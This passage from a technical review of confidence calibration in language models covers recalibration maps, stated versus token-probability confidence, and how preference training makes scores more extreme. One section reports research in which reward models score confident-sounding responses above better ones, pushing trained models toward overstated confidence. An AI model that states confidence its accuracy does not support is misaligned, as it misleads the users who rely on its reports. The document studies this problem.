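so the threshold $g(t)$ accepts exactly the same answers as before. Coverage and error depend only on which answers the system accepts, so every trade-off between them that was available before recalibration is still available, and there are no new ones. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves this for stated confidence. The argument for AUROC is just as short, and *proxymate* (2026) sets it out: $P^+ > P^-$ holds exactly when $g(P^+) > g(P^-)$, so no pair of cases changes its order.

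For example, a user can accept all 100 agent tasks from the previous section, of which 43% fail; the 70 with a stated confidence of at least 0.90, of which 44% fail; or the 20 with a stated confidence of 0.95, of which 30% fail. Temperature scaling moves the three cut-offs to 0.547, 0.574 and 0.599, but the three choices remain the same and AUROC stays at 0.522.

Temperature scaling of a single probability is strictly increasing for every $T > 0$. Platt scaling is strictly increasing only if its slope is positive. A negative slope reverses the ranking and turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$, so the sign is worth checking after a fit. The slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task that Shen tested.

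If the corrected scores are calibrated, answers accepted at 0.9 or above are right at least 90% of the time on average, so a user can choose a threshold based on the error rate they can tolerate. But if the raw score barely separates right answers from wrong ones, few or no corrected scores may reach that threshold.

### Isotonic regression and histogram binning can change the ranking

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, but it can merge different scores into ties. In the 100 tasks, it merged the stated 0.80 and 0.90, and AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.553. Histogram binning put the 0.90 group below the 0.80 group, which raised AUROC to 0.584. Both gains were measured on the same tasks used to fit the maps. If tasks with a stated 0.90 generally succeed more often than those with a stated 0.80, the reversed order will rank new tasks worse than the raw numbers would.

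The gain from isotonic regression on the calibration set follows from a theorem. A ROC curve plots, for each threshold, the share of successes the system accepts against the share of failures it accepts, and AUROC is the area under it. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2023) proves that isotonic regression replaces this curve with its convex hull, the tightest outline that has no dents. Here the threshold of 0.90 accepts 68% of the successes and 72% of the failures. That point lies in a dent, so isotonic regression removes it. Filling in dents never reduces the area, so AUROC on the calibration set can't fall. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for new cases.

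Ties also leave fewer thresholds to choose from. In Shen's experiments, isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3 on average, and sometimes to one.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes isotonic regression and histogram binning as monotone methods that leave the set of accepted answers unchanged. This is too strong for isotonic regression, which can tie scores that originally differed. It is wrong for histogram binning, because the fitting problem given by Guo and colleagues does not constrain the order of the bins' values. The paper's practical advice is sounder. It recommends against using histogram binning to decide which answers to accept, because binning discards the order of scores within each bin.

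### Temperature scaling cannot cross one half

A probability above 0.5 has positive log-odds, and dividing them by a positive temperature keeps them positive, so the corrected probability is still above 0.5. Likewise, scores below 0.5 stay below it, and a score of exactly 0.5 doesn't change.

This puts a floor under ECE for some overconfident models. Suppose that every raw score is above 0.5 and that accuracy, $\bar y$, is below 0.5. Let $\bar q$ be the mean corrected score and $\bar q_m$ its mean in bin $m$. Then, at any temperature,

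$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \bar q_m - \bar y_m \right| \;\ge\; \left| \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left( \bar q_m - \bar y_m \right) \right| = \left| \bar q - \bar y \right| \;>\; \tfrac{1}{2} - \bar y$$

The first inequality holds because errors in opposite directions can cancel in a sum but not in a sum of absolute values. The last holds because every corrected score, and therefore their mean, is above one half. Shen gives this proof, which works for any choice of bins.

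If the agent had succeeded on only 30 of its 100 tasks, for example, no temperature could have brought ECE down to 0.20. Raising the temperature brings ECE closer to that floor without reaching it, so a fitting program may keep increasing $T$ until it reaches the limit of its search range. This happened in eight of Shen's 22 combinations, and all eight ended near the floor. A fitted temperature at the search limit therefore suggests that the method is unsuitable, and widening the range won't help.

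Platt scaling has no such floor because its intercept can shift all the log-odds below zero. With a slope close to zero and an intercept of $\log(0.3/0.7) = -0.85$, it would give each of the 100 tasks a probability of about 0.30 and bring ECE close to zero.

A weaker version of the limit applies even when overall accuracy is above 0.5. If a model is right on 40% of the answers where it states 0.90, the corrected score for those answers is at least 10 percentage points too high at any temperature. This also holds for P(True), the token score for whether an answer is true, when the model chooses between only two options.

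*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling could raise ECE by up to 0.18 and concluded that there is usually no reason to restrict the correction to one parameter. That seems right for a single stated number, unless the calibration set is too small to estimate an intercept.

### Rare harm needs an intercept

A related problem affects estimates of rare harm even when all the scores are below one half. Suppose an agent gives some actions a 0.10 probability of causing harm and others 0.30, but the true rates are 0.01 and 0.03. The agent ranks the two groups correctly but overestimates both risks tenfold.

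Temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by $1/T$. Correcting the first group requires changing its log-odds from $-2.197$ to $-4.595$, a factor of 2.09, which gives $T = 0.478$. Correcting the second group requires changing its log-odds from $-0.847$ to $-3.476$, a factor of 4.10, so no single temperature corrects both groups.

Platt scaling can subtract as well as multiply. The shifts that the two groups need are similar, $-2.40$ and $-2.63$, so most of the correction is a subtraction. Solving two equations for two unknowns gives the exact fit:

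$$a = \frac{-3.476 + 4.595}{-0.847 + 2.197} = 0.829, \qquad b = -4.595 + 0.829 \times 2.197 = -2.774$$

The table compares this fit with three temperatures. The third minimises log loss when the two groups contain equal numbers of actions.

| Correction | 0.10 becomes | 0.30 becomes | 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.478, fitted to the first group | 0.010 | 0.145 | 0.500 |
| Temperature 0.244, fitted to the second group | 0.0001 | 0.030 | 0.500 |
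| Temperature 0.297, fitted to both | 0.0006 | 0.054 | 0.500 |
| Platt scaling | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.059 |

The compromise temperature underestimates harm in the first group and overestimates it in the second. For every 10,000 actions in each group, it predicts about 6 harmful ones in the first, where 100 occur, and about 540 in the second, where 300 occur. The underestimate is more dangerous because it makes the lower-rated actions look almost risk-free. Temperatures below 1 also raise scores above one half, even though the agent has been overestimating harm. At $T = 0.478$, a stated 0.70 becomes 0.855.

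Platt scaling has two parameters, so it can exactly fit any two points with different scores, as long as both rates lie strictly between 0 and 1. The exact fit is therefore no evidence that Platt scaling is accurate at other scores, and its value of 0.059 for a stated 0.50 is an extrapolation. Histogram binning and isotonic regression would also reproduce the two rates exactly. With harm this rare, the main difficulty is finding enough harmful cases to estimate the rates at all, which is covered in the section on text-only APIs.

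### Why a full list of options is less restricted

The floor at one half comes from having only two outcomes. With $K$ options, let $r_j$ be the probability of option $j$ divided by that of the top option, so that every $r_j$ is at most 1. Rabanser and Papernot write the corrected probability of the top option as

$$q_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne \text{top}} r_j^{1/T}}$$

With two options, the sum has one term, which is at most 1, so the result cannot fall below one half. With more options, the sum can exceed 1. For example, if an answer has probability 0.80 and four other options have 0.05 each, the answer's probability falls to 0.39 at $T = 3$. As $T$ grows, every term approaches 1 and the result approaches $1/K$, as Guo and colleagues note. The same proof as before then gives a lower floor for ECE, which is at least $1/K - \bar y$ when accuracy is below $1/K$. With four options,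 this floor matters only for models that do worse than guessing.

The difference is easiest to see if a model's remaining probability is spread evenly over the other $K-1$ options. For a top option with probability $p$, temperature scaling then gives

$$\log \frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{T} \log \frac{p}{1-p} - \left(1 - \frac{1}{T}\right) \log (K-1)$$

This is Platt scaling with an intercept that depends on $T$ and $K$. The intercept is zero when $K = 2$, so it does not help correct a single stated number. When $T$ is above 1 and $K$ is above 2, the intercept is negative and can push the score below one half.

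The vector form can be used even with a text-only API. Wang, Szarvas and colleagues did this by asking models to state a probability for every label. This requires a fixed list of options. "Harm" and "no harm" are two outcomes, so a stated probability of harm is still subject to the two-outcome limit.

The proof about ranking doesn't apply to the vector form either, as the reordered answers in the previous section showed. Different temperatures can produce different orders. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example in which three images with four possible classes rank A, B, C at a temperature of 1, but B, A, C at 0.3 and A, C, B at 3.

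Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps affect very few cases because two scores are equal only at isolated temperatures. This doesn't follow, since two answers that swap order at one temperature can stay swapped over a wide range of temperatures beyond it. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect is small. On three image classifiers, temperature scaling lowered ECE but left the trade-off between coverage and accuracy largely unchanged.

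### Calibration on average, subgroups and single cases

Suppose a model gives a set of actions a stated harm probability of 0.10. Nine in ten of these actions only read files and never cause harm. The rest delete files and cause harm 10% of the time. The average harm rate is 0.01, so a recalibrator maps 0.10 to 0.01, and the corrected score is perfectly calibrated on average. For deletions, however, the original 0.10 was right, and the corrected score is ten times too low.

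Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, separate the errors that a recalibrator can remove from those it cannot. Let $m$ be the probability of the event given everything known about the case, $q(P)$ the frequency of the event among cases with score $P$, and $f$ the recalibrator. The expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - f(P))^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[m(1-m)\big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(m - q(P))^2\big]}_{\text{hidden by the score}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(P) - q(P))^2\big]}_{\text{mapping error}}$$

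To prove it, we write $Y - f(P)$ as $(Y - m) + (m - q(P)) + (q(P) - f(P))$ and square it. The cross terms average to zero because $m$ is the mean of $Y$ given the known facts and $q(P)$ is the mean of $m$ at each score. Only the last term contains $f$. In the example, recalibration removes a mapping error of 0.0081 and lowers the Brier score from 0.0180 to 0.0099. The remainder is 0.0090 of noise and 0.0009 from the difference between reading and deleting. Removing that 0.0009 requires information beyond the score.

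Calibration researchers call the middle term grouping loss. It can be large even when ECE is zero. Dey and colleagues describe a model that assigns every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of them. All its mistakes are on questions where it confuses minutes with hours. Anyone who looked at the type of question could predict every error, but a recalibrator that sees only the score could not, because every answer has the same score.

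*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) looked for this kind of pattern in twelve language models on four benchmarks. In many model-benchmark pairs, overconfidence in some regions and underconfidence in others partly cancelled in the overall figures. Other pairs were biased in much the same way throughout. Where the differences between regions were large, corrections based on the input's content reduced error in the worst regions more than isotonic regression or temperature scaling did.

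Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that scores be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, even if the groups overlap. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) gives the example that if medicine is one of the groups, the scores must be right on average for medical questions too. The guarantee doesn't cover groups left out of the collection. An agent's command often shows the type of action, so a user with a text-only API could fit separate maps for reads and deletions if there were enough labelled cases of each.

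Calibration cannot be measured for a single case, however finely cases are grouped. A particular deletion happens once and either causes harm or doesn't, so there is no frequency to compare with its score. *Local Calibration* (Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2021) therefore measures calibration error over neighbourhoods of similar cases. In the best-calibrated confidence bin of an image classifier, the overall error was 0.0061 but the average local error was 0.0411. Some of that difference may be noise, because the measure takes absolute values and so chance errors in small neighbourhoods do not cancel. Larger neighbourhoods reduce the noise but average over cases that are less alike.

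## Which score is better calibrated after instruction tuning

A recalibrator has less to correct if the raw score is already close to how often the model is right. The token scores of large base models were often this close on multiple-choice questions. Training on human preferences made these scores less well calibrated, and since 2023 researchers have disagreed about whether a tuned model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token score.

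### Base models and the loss of calibration

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on questions with lettered options. The tests included BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The probabilities the largest model gave to the options were close to how often those options were correct, even on questions written to exploit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

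The same study included a short experiment with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a reward model learns from people's choices between responses, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that get a high reward. After this training, the option probabilities looked badly calibrated, but applying a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations.

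If a base model gives four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, multiplying its logits by 2.5 raises the top probability to 0.98. A temperature of 2.5 divides the logits by the same amount and brings the top probability back to 0.70. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that no temperature could fix.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can make token probabilities less calibrated. For a subset of MMLU, it plots the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the options A to D against how often that option was right. The base model was highly calibrated, but the post-trained model was significantly worse. This does not seem to be because the model lost knowledge, since the two versions were about equally accurate on the multiple-choice parts of a separate set of exams.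 Tian and colleagues found that the chat version of Llama-2-70B, an open model, also generally had worse-calibrated probabilities than the base version.

### Stated confidence against sampled answers

Tian and colleagues then asked whether stated confidence could make up for the lost calibration. They tested five models trained on human preferences: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The models answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions. The researchers used a language model to check whether each answer matched the reference answer.

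The paper compares stated confidence with the models' "conditional probabilities", which the researchers estimated from repeated samples rather than logits because many of the services did not return token probabilities. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped the ones that meant the same thing, and used the share of the most common answer as the score. If seven of the ten answers were "Paris", the score was 0.7.

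The table lists ECE for this sampled frequency and for the simplest form of stated confidence, where the model gives one guess and its probability in a single reply. "Scaled" means after temperature scaling.

| Model and dataset | Sampled frequency, raw | Sampled frequency, scaled | Stated confidence, raw | Stated confidence, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.097 | 0.068 | 0.076 |
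| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.234 | 0.084 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.317 | 0.389 | 0.256 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.165 | 0.201 | 0.084 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.334 | 0.350 | 0.156 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 | 0.079 | 0.049 | 0.059 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 | 0.149 | 0.265 | 0.103 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 | 0.304 | 0.440 | 0.134 |
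| Claude 2, TriviaQA | 0.089 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.181 | 0.176 | 0.204 | 0.054 |
| Claude 2, TruthfulQA | 0.409 | 0.368 | 0.345 | 0.115 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.071 | 0.067 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, SciQ | 0.266 | 0.189 | 0.196 | 0.053 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.361 | 0.386 | 0.172 |

Stated confidence had a lower raw ECE than sampled frequency in 12 of the 15 rows, but usually not by much, with averages of 0.220 and 0.254. After temperature scaling, stated confidence was ahead in every row, and the averages were 0.101 and 0.200. Much of the paper's main reported advantage therefore appears only after a correction that needs labelled data.

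Each temperature was fitted on a fifth of the same dataset, about 200 labelled questions. This favours scaling, because the model was then tested on questions of the same kind. Even so, scaling slightly raised the ECE of stated confidence for three models on TriviaQA, where ECE was already low. This can happen because the fit minimises log loss, not ECE.

The comparison after temperature scaling also puts sampled frequency at a disadvantage. When all ten answers agree, the frequency is exactly 1, and no temperature can lower it unless the program first replaces it with a smaller number. A second sampled score, the share of samples in which ChatGPT called its own answer true, barely changed under scaling (from 0.312 to 0.309 on SciQ, for example), probably for the same reason. Taking 20 samples instead of 10 did not help ChatGPT much.

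Default sampling settings further distorted the Claude models' sampled frequencies, which could be much more extreme than the underlying probabilities. The researchers used each service's defaults, and Claude's default top-p was 0.7. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough of them to reach the given total probability. A token with probability 0.72 would therefore be the only candidate and appear in ten samples out of ten.

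#### Other measures and other prompts

Stated confidence beats token probabilities more clearly on ECE than on the other metrics. After temperature scaling, stated confidence had the lower Brier score in 10 of the 15 rows, but it did worse on TriviaQA for four of the five models. It compared least favorably for Claude 1, with a Brier score of 0.160 against 0.117 for token probabilities on TriviaQA, and 0.247 against 0.195 on SciQ.

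The two methods ranked answers about equally well. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, and stated confidence scored higher in 8 of 15 rows. Unlike AUROC, this area rises when the answers themselves are more accurate, and the two methods did not score the same answers, since one used the most common of ten samples and the other used a single reply.

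The wording of the request affected calibration as much as the choice of score did. On SciQ, ChatGPT's sampled frequency had a raw ECE of 0.256. Its stated confidence had a raw ECE of 0.234 when the model gave it with the answer, 0.340 when the researchers asked for it in a second turn, and 0.065 when they asked for four guesses with a probability for each. Using only the second-turn prompt would have made sampled frequency look better calibrated on SciQ. Over all 15 rows, asking for four guesses gave an average raw ECE of 0.134, about half that of sampled frequency. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer did not improve calibration.

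### Findings against stated confidence

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) made nearly the same comparison and found the opposite, that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence. However, its samples came from a prompt for step-by-step reasoning and a stated confidence, whereas Tian and colleagues took theirs from a prompt for only a short guess.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) compared stated confidence with actual token probabilities in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* and found the token score generally more accurate, particularly on less common questions. The model wrote only whether it was certain or uncertain about its answer, and the researchers used a threshold to sort the token score into the same two categories, so the study did not compare two calibrated numbers. Setting the threshold required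 labelled questions from the same domain, which gave the token score a small recalibration that the model's stated confidence did not receive.

More recent evidence also favours token-probability scores for ranking. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested five confidence methods on nine instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, with factual questions from four datasets. P(True), a token-probability score, had the highest average AUROC. Stated confidence changed the most when the researchers reworded the prompt. For example, GPT-4o's stated confidence in one answer ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven versions of the request, while that answer's length-normalised likelihood stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 across ten versions of the prompt used to measure it.

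The prompts for stated confidence were reworded more heavily than those for the token score. Rewordings for stated confidence changed the scale from 0–1 to 0–10 or 0–100, or replaced numbers with phrases such as "almost certain". Those for the token score only varied the instruction to answer briefly. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it was hard to change the answer prompt more without making it ambiguous. Their result supports the claim that token scores withstand small rewordings, but it does not show that they are robust to prompt changes in general.

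### Outcomes that nobody can know in advance

All these studies used questions with a known answer. If a model can reliably answer such questions correctly, probabilities near 1 can be well calibrated. Predictions about a particular person are different because the available facts may not determine the outcome. Suppose 60% of people with a given age, job and education earn more than a certain amount. If a model is given only those three facts about someone, the best probability it can give is 0.6, however capable it is.

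*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) tested 17 models on five prediction tasks built from US Census data. The researchers first read the scores from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. These scores ranked people well, but both base and instruction-tuned models were badly calibrated. Base models gave probabilities that were too close to the middle. Instruction tuning pushed them too far toward 0 and 1, regardless of how uncertain the outcome was.

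In a separate experiment, the tuned models stated the risk as a number in a chat, which substantially improved their calibration. The wording of the request also changed, so the improvement may not come from the stated number alone. The result is still the best evidence here for preferring stated confidence when the outcome is uncertain. Estimating harm is more like these tasks than like trivia, because the facts an agent has before it acts often leave open whether the action will do damage.

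On these tasks, the token scores were miscalibrated before tuning too, but in the opposite direction. This limits the older claim that tuning ruins a well-calibrated score.

### Why preference training makes scores more extreme

#### Rewards and token probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues expected RLHF to damage calibration, because it concentrates a model's predictions on the behaviour that earns the most reward. A formula from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, makes the mechanism more precise. DPO treats the reward of a response as a multiple $\beta$ of the logarithm of its probability after training divided by its probability before. For a lettered option $k$ with reward $r_k$, rearranging gives

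$$\log \pi_k = \log \pi^0_k + \frac{r_k}{\beta} + c$$

where $\pi^0_k$ and $\pi_k$ are the probabilities before and after training and $c$ is the same for all options. Training adds the scaled reward to the logit.

Suppose now that the reward is higher for options that the base model already found likely, with $r_k = \gamma \log \pi^0_k$. This is plausible to a degree, since people tend to prefer right answers and likelier options are more often right. Then

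$$\pi_k \propto \left(\pi^0_k\right)^{1 + \gamma/\beta}$$

and the trained model is a sharpened copy of the base model. Temperature scaling with $T = 1 + \gamma/\beta$ restores the original probabilities exactly, and a temperature of 2.5 corresponds to $\gamma/\beta = 1.5$. If the reward also favours some options for unrelated reasons, such as their tone, it shifts their logits in ways that no single temperature can undo.

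#### Reward models that prefer high stated confidence

Stated confidence is text, so a reward model can directly favour responses that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of identical responses. They added a confidence of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other, and recorded which copy the reward model scored higher.

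ArmoRM, a widely available reward model, scored the high-confidence copy of a good response higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. For bad responses, the counts were 2,598 and 374. This bias toward high confidence could outweigh quality. Without added confidence statements, ArmoRM scored the good response higher in 2,737 pairs and the bad one higher in 231. When the good response carried a low confidence and the bad one a high confidence, the bad response scored higher in 1,754 pairs and the good one in 1,198. A DPO model used as a reward model had a much weaker version of the same bias. It scored the high-confidence copy of a good response higher 1,780 times and the low-confidence copy higher 1,205 times.

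The evidence that biased rewards lead to worse calibration is mixed. Leng and colleagues compared two models before and after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the reinforcement learning step in RLHF, on six datasets with two ways of prompting. They reported higher ECE after PPO, but in their table ECE rose in 11 of the 24 comparisons and fell in 13.

Part of the explanation is that accuracy also changed. On the maths problems of GSM8K, with step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B improved from 55% to 74% correct after PPO, and its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. If so, the mean stated confidence rose from 0.985 to 0.996. The model's calibration improved even though it became more confident, because its accuracy rose more than its confidence.

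Two further versions of each model provide a stronger test of the cause. Both were trained on prompts that sometimes asked for a confidence, one with the ordinary reward model and the other with a reward model retrained to reward high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The version with the retrained reward model had the lower ECE in all 24 comparisons. Since the reward model was the intended difference between the versions, it does seem to affect stated confidence when training includes confidence statements. Ranking improved less consistently. For Mistral 7B's direct answers, the retrained reward model lowered AUROC on five of the six datasets.

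#### Separate internal signals

A model might also contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence does not reflect. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in small open models' activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. They fitted one linear function of the activations to predict how often the model would answer a question correctly, and another to predict its stated confidence.

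Both predictions worked on new questions, explaining 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. But the two predictions relied on almost unrelated directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

The two signals can be related even if their directions are perpendicular. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance of the two predictions is $w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2$, which can be far from zero even when $w_1^\top w_2 = 0$. The measured similarity supports the idea that the signals are separate, but it doesn't show how much information they share.

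Asking for the answer and the confidence together seemed to worsen the mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy. When the model only rated its chances, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy had a similarity of up to 0.26. When it solved the problem and gave its rating in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. These values come from different layers, 21 and 15, so the change within any one layer is smaller than the difference between them.

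This split between accuracy and stated confidence existed in a base model, so preference training cannot have created it. Stated confidence was much higher in tuned models, however. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 48% on MMLU questions in one experiment, and the tuned version averaged 87.8% in another. The size of the increase is uncertain, because a further experiment in the same paper gives the base model an average of only 18.7% on MMLU. Miao and Ungar could raise or lower the tuned models' stated confidence by adding a direction they had found in the base models, so at least part of the internal mechanism that produces the number seems to survive tuning.

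Evidence from outputs alone also suggests that stated confidence depends on more than whether an answer is true. Kim and Kang supplied answers to five instruction-tuned models and asked only for the probability that each answer was correct. On average, the models gave a correct answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same number in 46% of pairs and gave the wrong answer a higher number in 22%. On TriviaQA, switching between two accepted forms of the same correct answer changed confidence by 0.114, about twice the average difference between correct and wrong answers.

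### The same answers scored in different prompts

The studies above differ in their models, questions and grading, and usually in the answers they score. Kim and Kang removed most of these differences by keeping the answers, stated confidences and correctness labels fixed within each of 20 pairings of model and dataset, and changing only the prompt in which they read the token score. They used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and obtained the answers and stated confidences with Tian and colleagues' one-reply prompt.

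They measured the length-normalised likelihood of each answer in three contexts. The first was a prompt with only the question followed by "Answer:". The second was the same, except that "Answer:" began the model's reply instead of ending the prompt. The third was the prompt that had produced the answer. The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
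| Token score, bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

On average, stated confidence ranks answers better than the token score after a bare question, but worse in the prompt that produced the answer. The token score's AUROC was higher in the second prompt in all 20 settings. A strictly increasing recalibrator could not have caused this rise, because it preserves the order of the answers, and the change of prompt altered that order.

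The token score's mean ECE was almost identical under the two prompts, at 0.309 and 0.308, because large changes in individual settings went in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. The difference in ECE between stated confidence and the token score changed by 0.287 on average, almost as much as its average size after the bare question, 0.304. In 8 of the 20 settings, the two prompts gave different answers about which score was better calibrated, and the 95% intervals for the difference excluded zero under both prompts.

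Which prompt gave the better-calibrated token score depended on accuracy. As the first section described, the mean token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 in the producing prompt. If every answer had exactly these scores, ECE at 30% accuracy would be 0.15 after the bare question and 0.43 in the producing prompt. At 70% accuracy, it would be 0.55 and 0.03. The two prompts would tie at 44% accuracy, halfway between the scores. The real data followed this pattern closely. The token score was better calibrated in the producing prompt in 8 of the 10 settings where accuracy was above 50%, and in none where it was below 50%.

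The effect of the grading rule depends on the prompt in the same way. On the 15 settings without TruthfulQA, switching from lenient grading to exact match changed the difference in ECE between the two scores by 0.181 after a bare question but by only 0.005 in the producing prompt. After a bare question, the token score was usually below accuracy and stated confidence above it, so the lower accuracy under exact match favoured the token score. In the producing prompt, both scores were too high, and stricter grading raised their ECE about equally.

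#### Which part of the prompt matters

To find the cause, Kim and Kang added the parts of the producing prompt one at a time. The request for a probability had almost no effect on ranking. Most of the change came from an instruction to give only a short guess, which raised the token score's AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722 when "Answer:" opened the reply. This is probably because a chat model normally answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer has a low probability whether or not it is right.

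This makes the bare question a poor baseline for chat models, and some of the largest reversals depend on it. Switching from the short-guess instruction to the producing prompt changed the ECE difference by only 0.113 and the AUROC difference by 0.050, and the intervals did not support a reversal in any setting. The comparison is much more stable when the token score comes from a prompt that at least asks for the kind of answer being scored.

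The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, including Qwen2.5-72B. In base models, it was about half as large when measured by ECE, and the token score's AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. The base-model results are less reliable because the replies often did not follow the requested format, and only 12% of one model's replies were usable.

Results on multiple-choice questions were also less sensitive to the prompt. When the model saw lettered options and answered with a letter, changing the prompt moved the ECE difference by at most 0.057 for four of the five models. For the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, it moved the difference by 0.148 and 0.343 on the two datasets tested.

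### What is left of the earlier verdicts

Kim and Kang also reviewed how published studies had made the comparison. From 22 candidates, they kept the 12 that measured both kinds of score and drew a conclusion about them. Several studies used more than one method, for a total of 15. The papers stated the prompt and answer position for 11 of these methods and linked code for 7. As Kim and Kang reconstructed them, 9 methods took the probability-based score from a prompt that did not ask for confidence, and 6 took it from one that did. The search was targeted and mostly used a single rater, so the review can't show how common each practice is. It does show that studies of the same question have often measured different things.

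The results of Tian and colleagues support a narrower conclusion, that stated confidence usually had a lower ECE than the frequency of sampled answers for large models in 2023. Those tables did not compare stated confidence with token probabilities, so they don't show which of the two is better calibrated. Kim and Kang used the same request for stated confidence but compared it with actual token probabilities. They found that the token score had the lower average ECE with all three prompts, by 0.124 to 0.137.

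Differences in accuracy probably explain much of this disagreement. A model that habitually states about 0.9 will look well calibrated on questions it gets 90% right and badly calibrated on harder ones. In the 2023 results, the same five models, given the same request, had an average raw ECE for stated confidence of 0.057 on TriviaQA, 0.220 on SciQ and 0.382 on TruthfulQA. When the researchers asked for words instead of numbers, ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose less confident phrases on TruthfulQA, but their ECE was still high. In the 2026 experiment, the small models often answered incorrectly, but they stated an average confidence of 0.813 for their wrong answers, compared with 0.913 for their right ones.

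Ni and colleagues took the token score from the prompt that produced the answer. Their preference for it agrees with the AUROC figures of 0.757 and 0.702 from that prompt. Neither result implies that the raw token score can be used as a probability. Its average in that prompt exceeded accuracy in all 20 settings.

The early results on lettered options are least open to this criticism, since the choice of prompt usually matters less there. The census study also used lettered options, but its comparison with stated risk changed the prompt, so part of the advantage it found for stated numbers could come from the new wording.

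When both scores are available, these results favour using the token score from the prompt that produces the answer, where it ranks answers better on average. They do not show that either raw score is calibrated in general. Kim and Kang also found that a recalibrator fitted in one prompt does not carry over to another, so the user has to keep the same prompt after choosing it.

### Reasoning models

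The token score is even harder to interpret when a model reasons at length before it answers. Once the model has reasoned its way to 42, the probability that it writes "42" as the final answer is close to 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The uncertainty is in which reasoning trace the model would produce, and a single trace does not show it.

There is little direct evidence on which score is better calibrated for models that reason before answering. Kim and Kang switched off Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning mode and tested no other reasoning model. In their literature search, they found two 2025 studies of stated confidence in reasoning models, but neither measured a token score.

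The available evidence covers only stated confidence, which remains too high. Wang and colleagues found that their three open models rarely stated a confidence below 0.5. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with a reward that subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. ECE fell, but AUROC did not rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of maths problems, than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

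Their explanation is that training can only reinforce numbers the model actually tries. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model states the value $c_i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for stating it, and $J$ the average reward. The training signal for that value is

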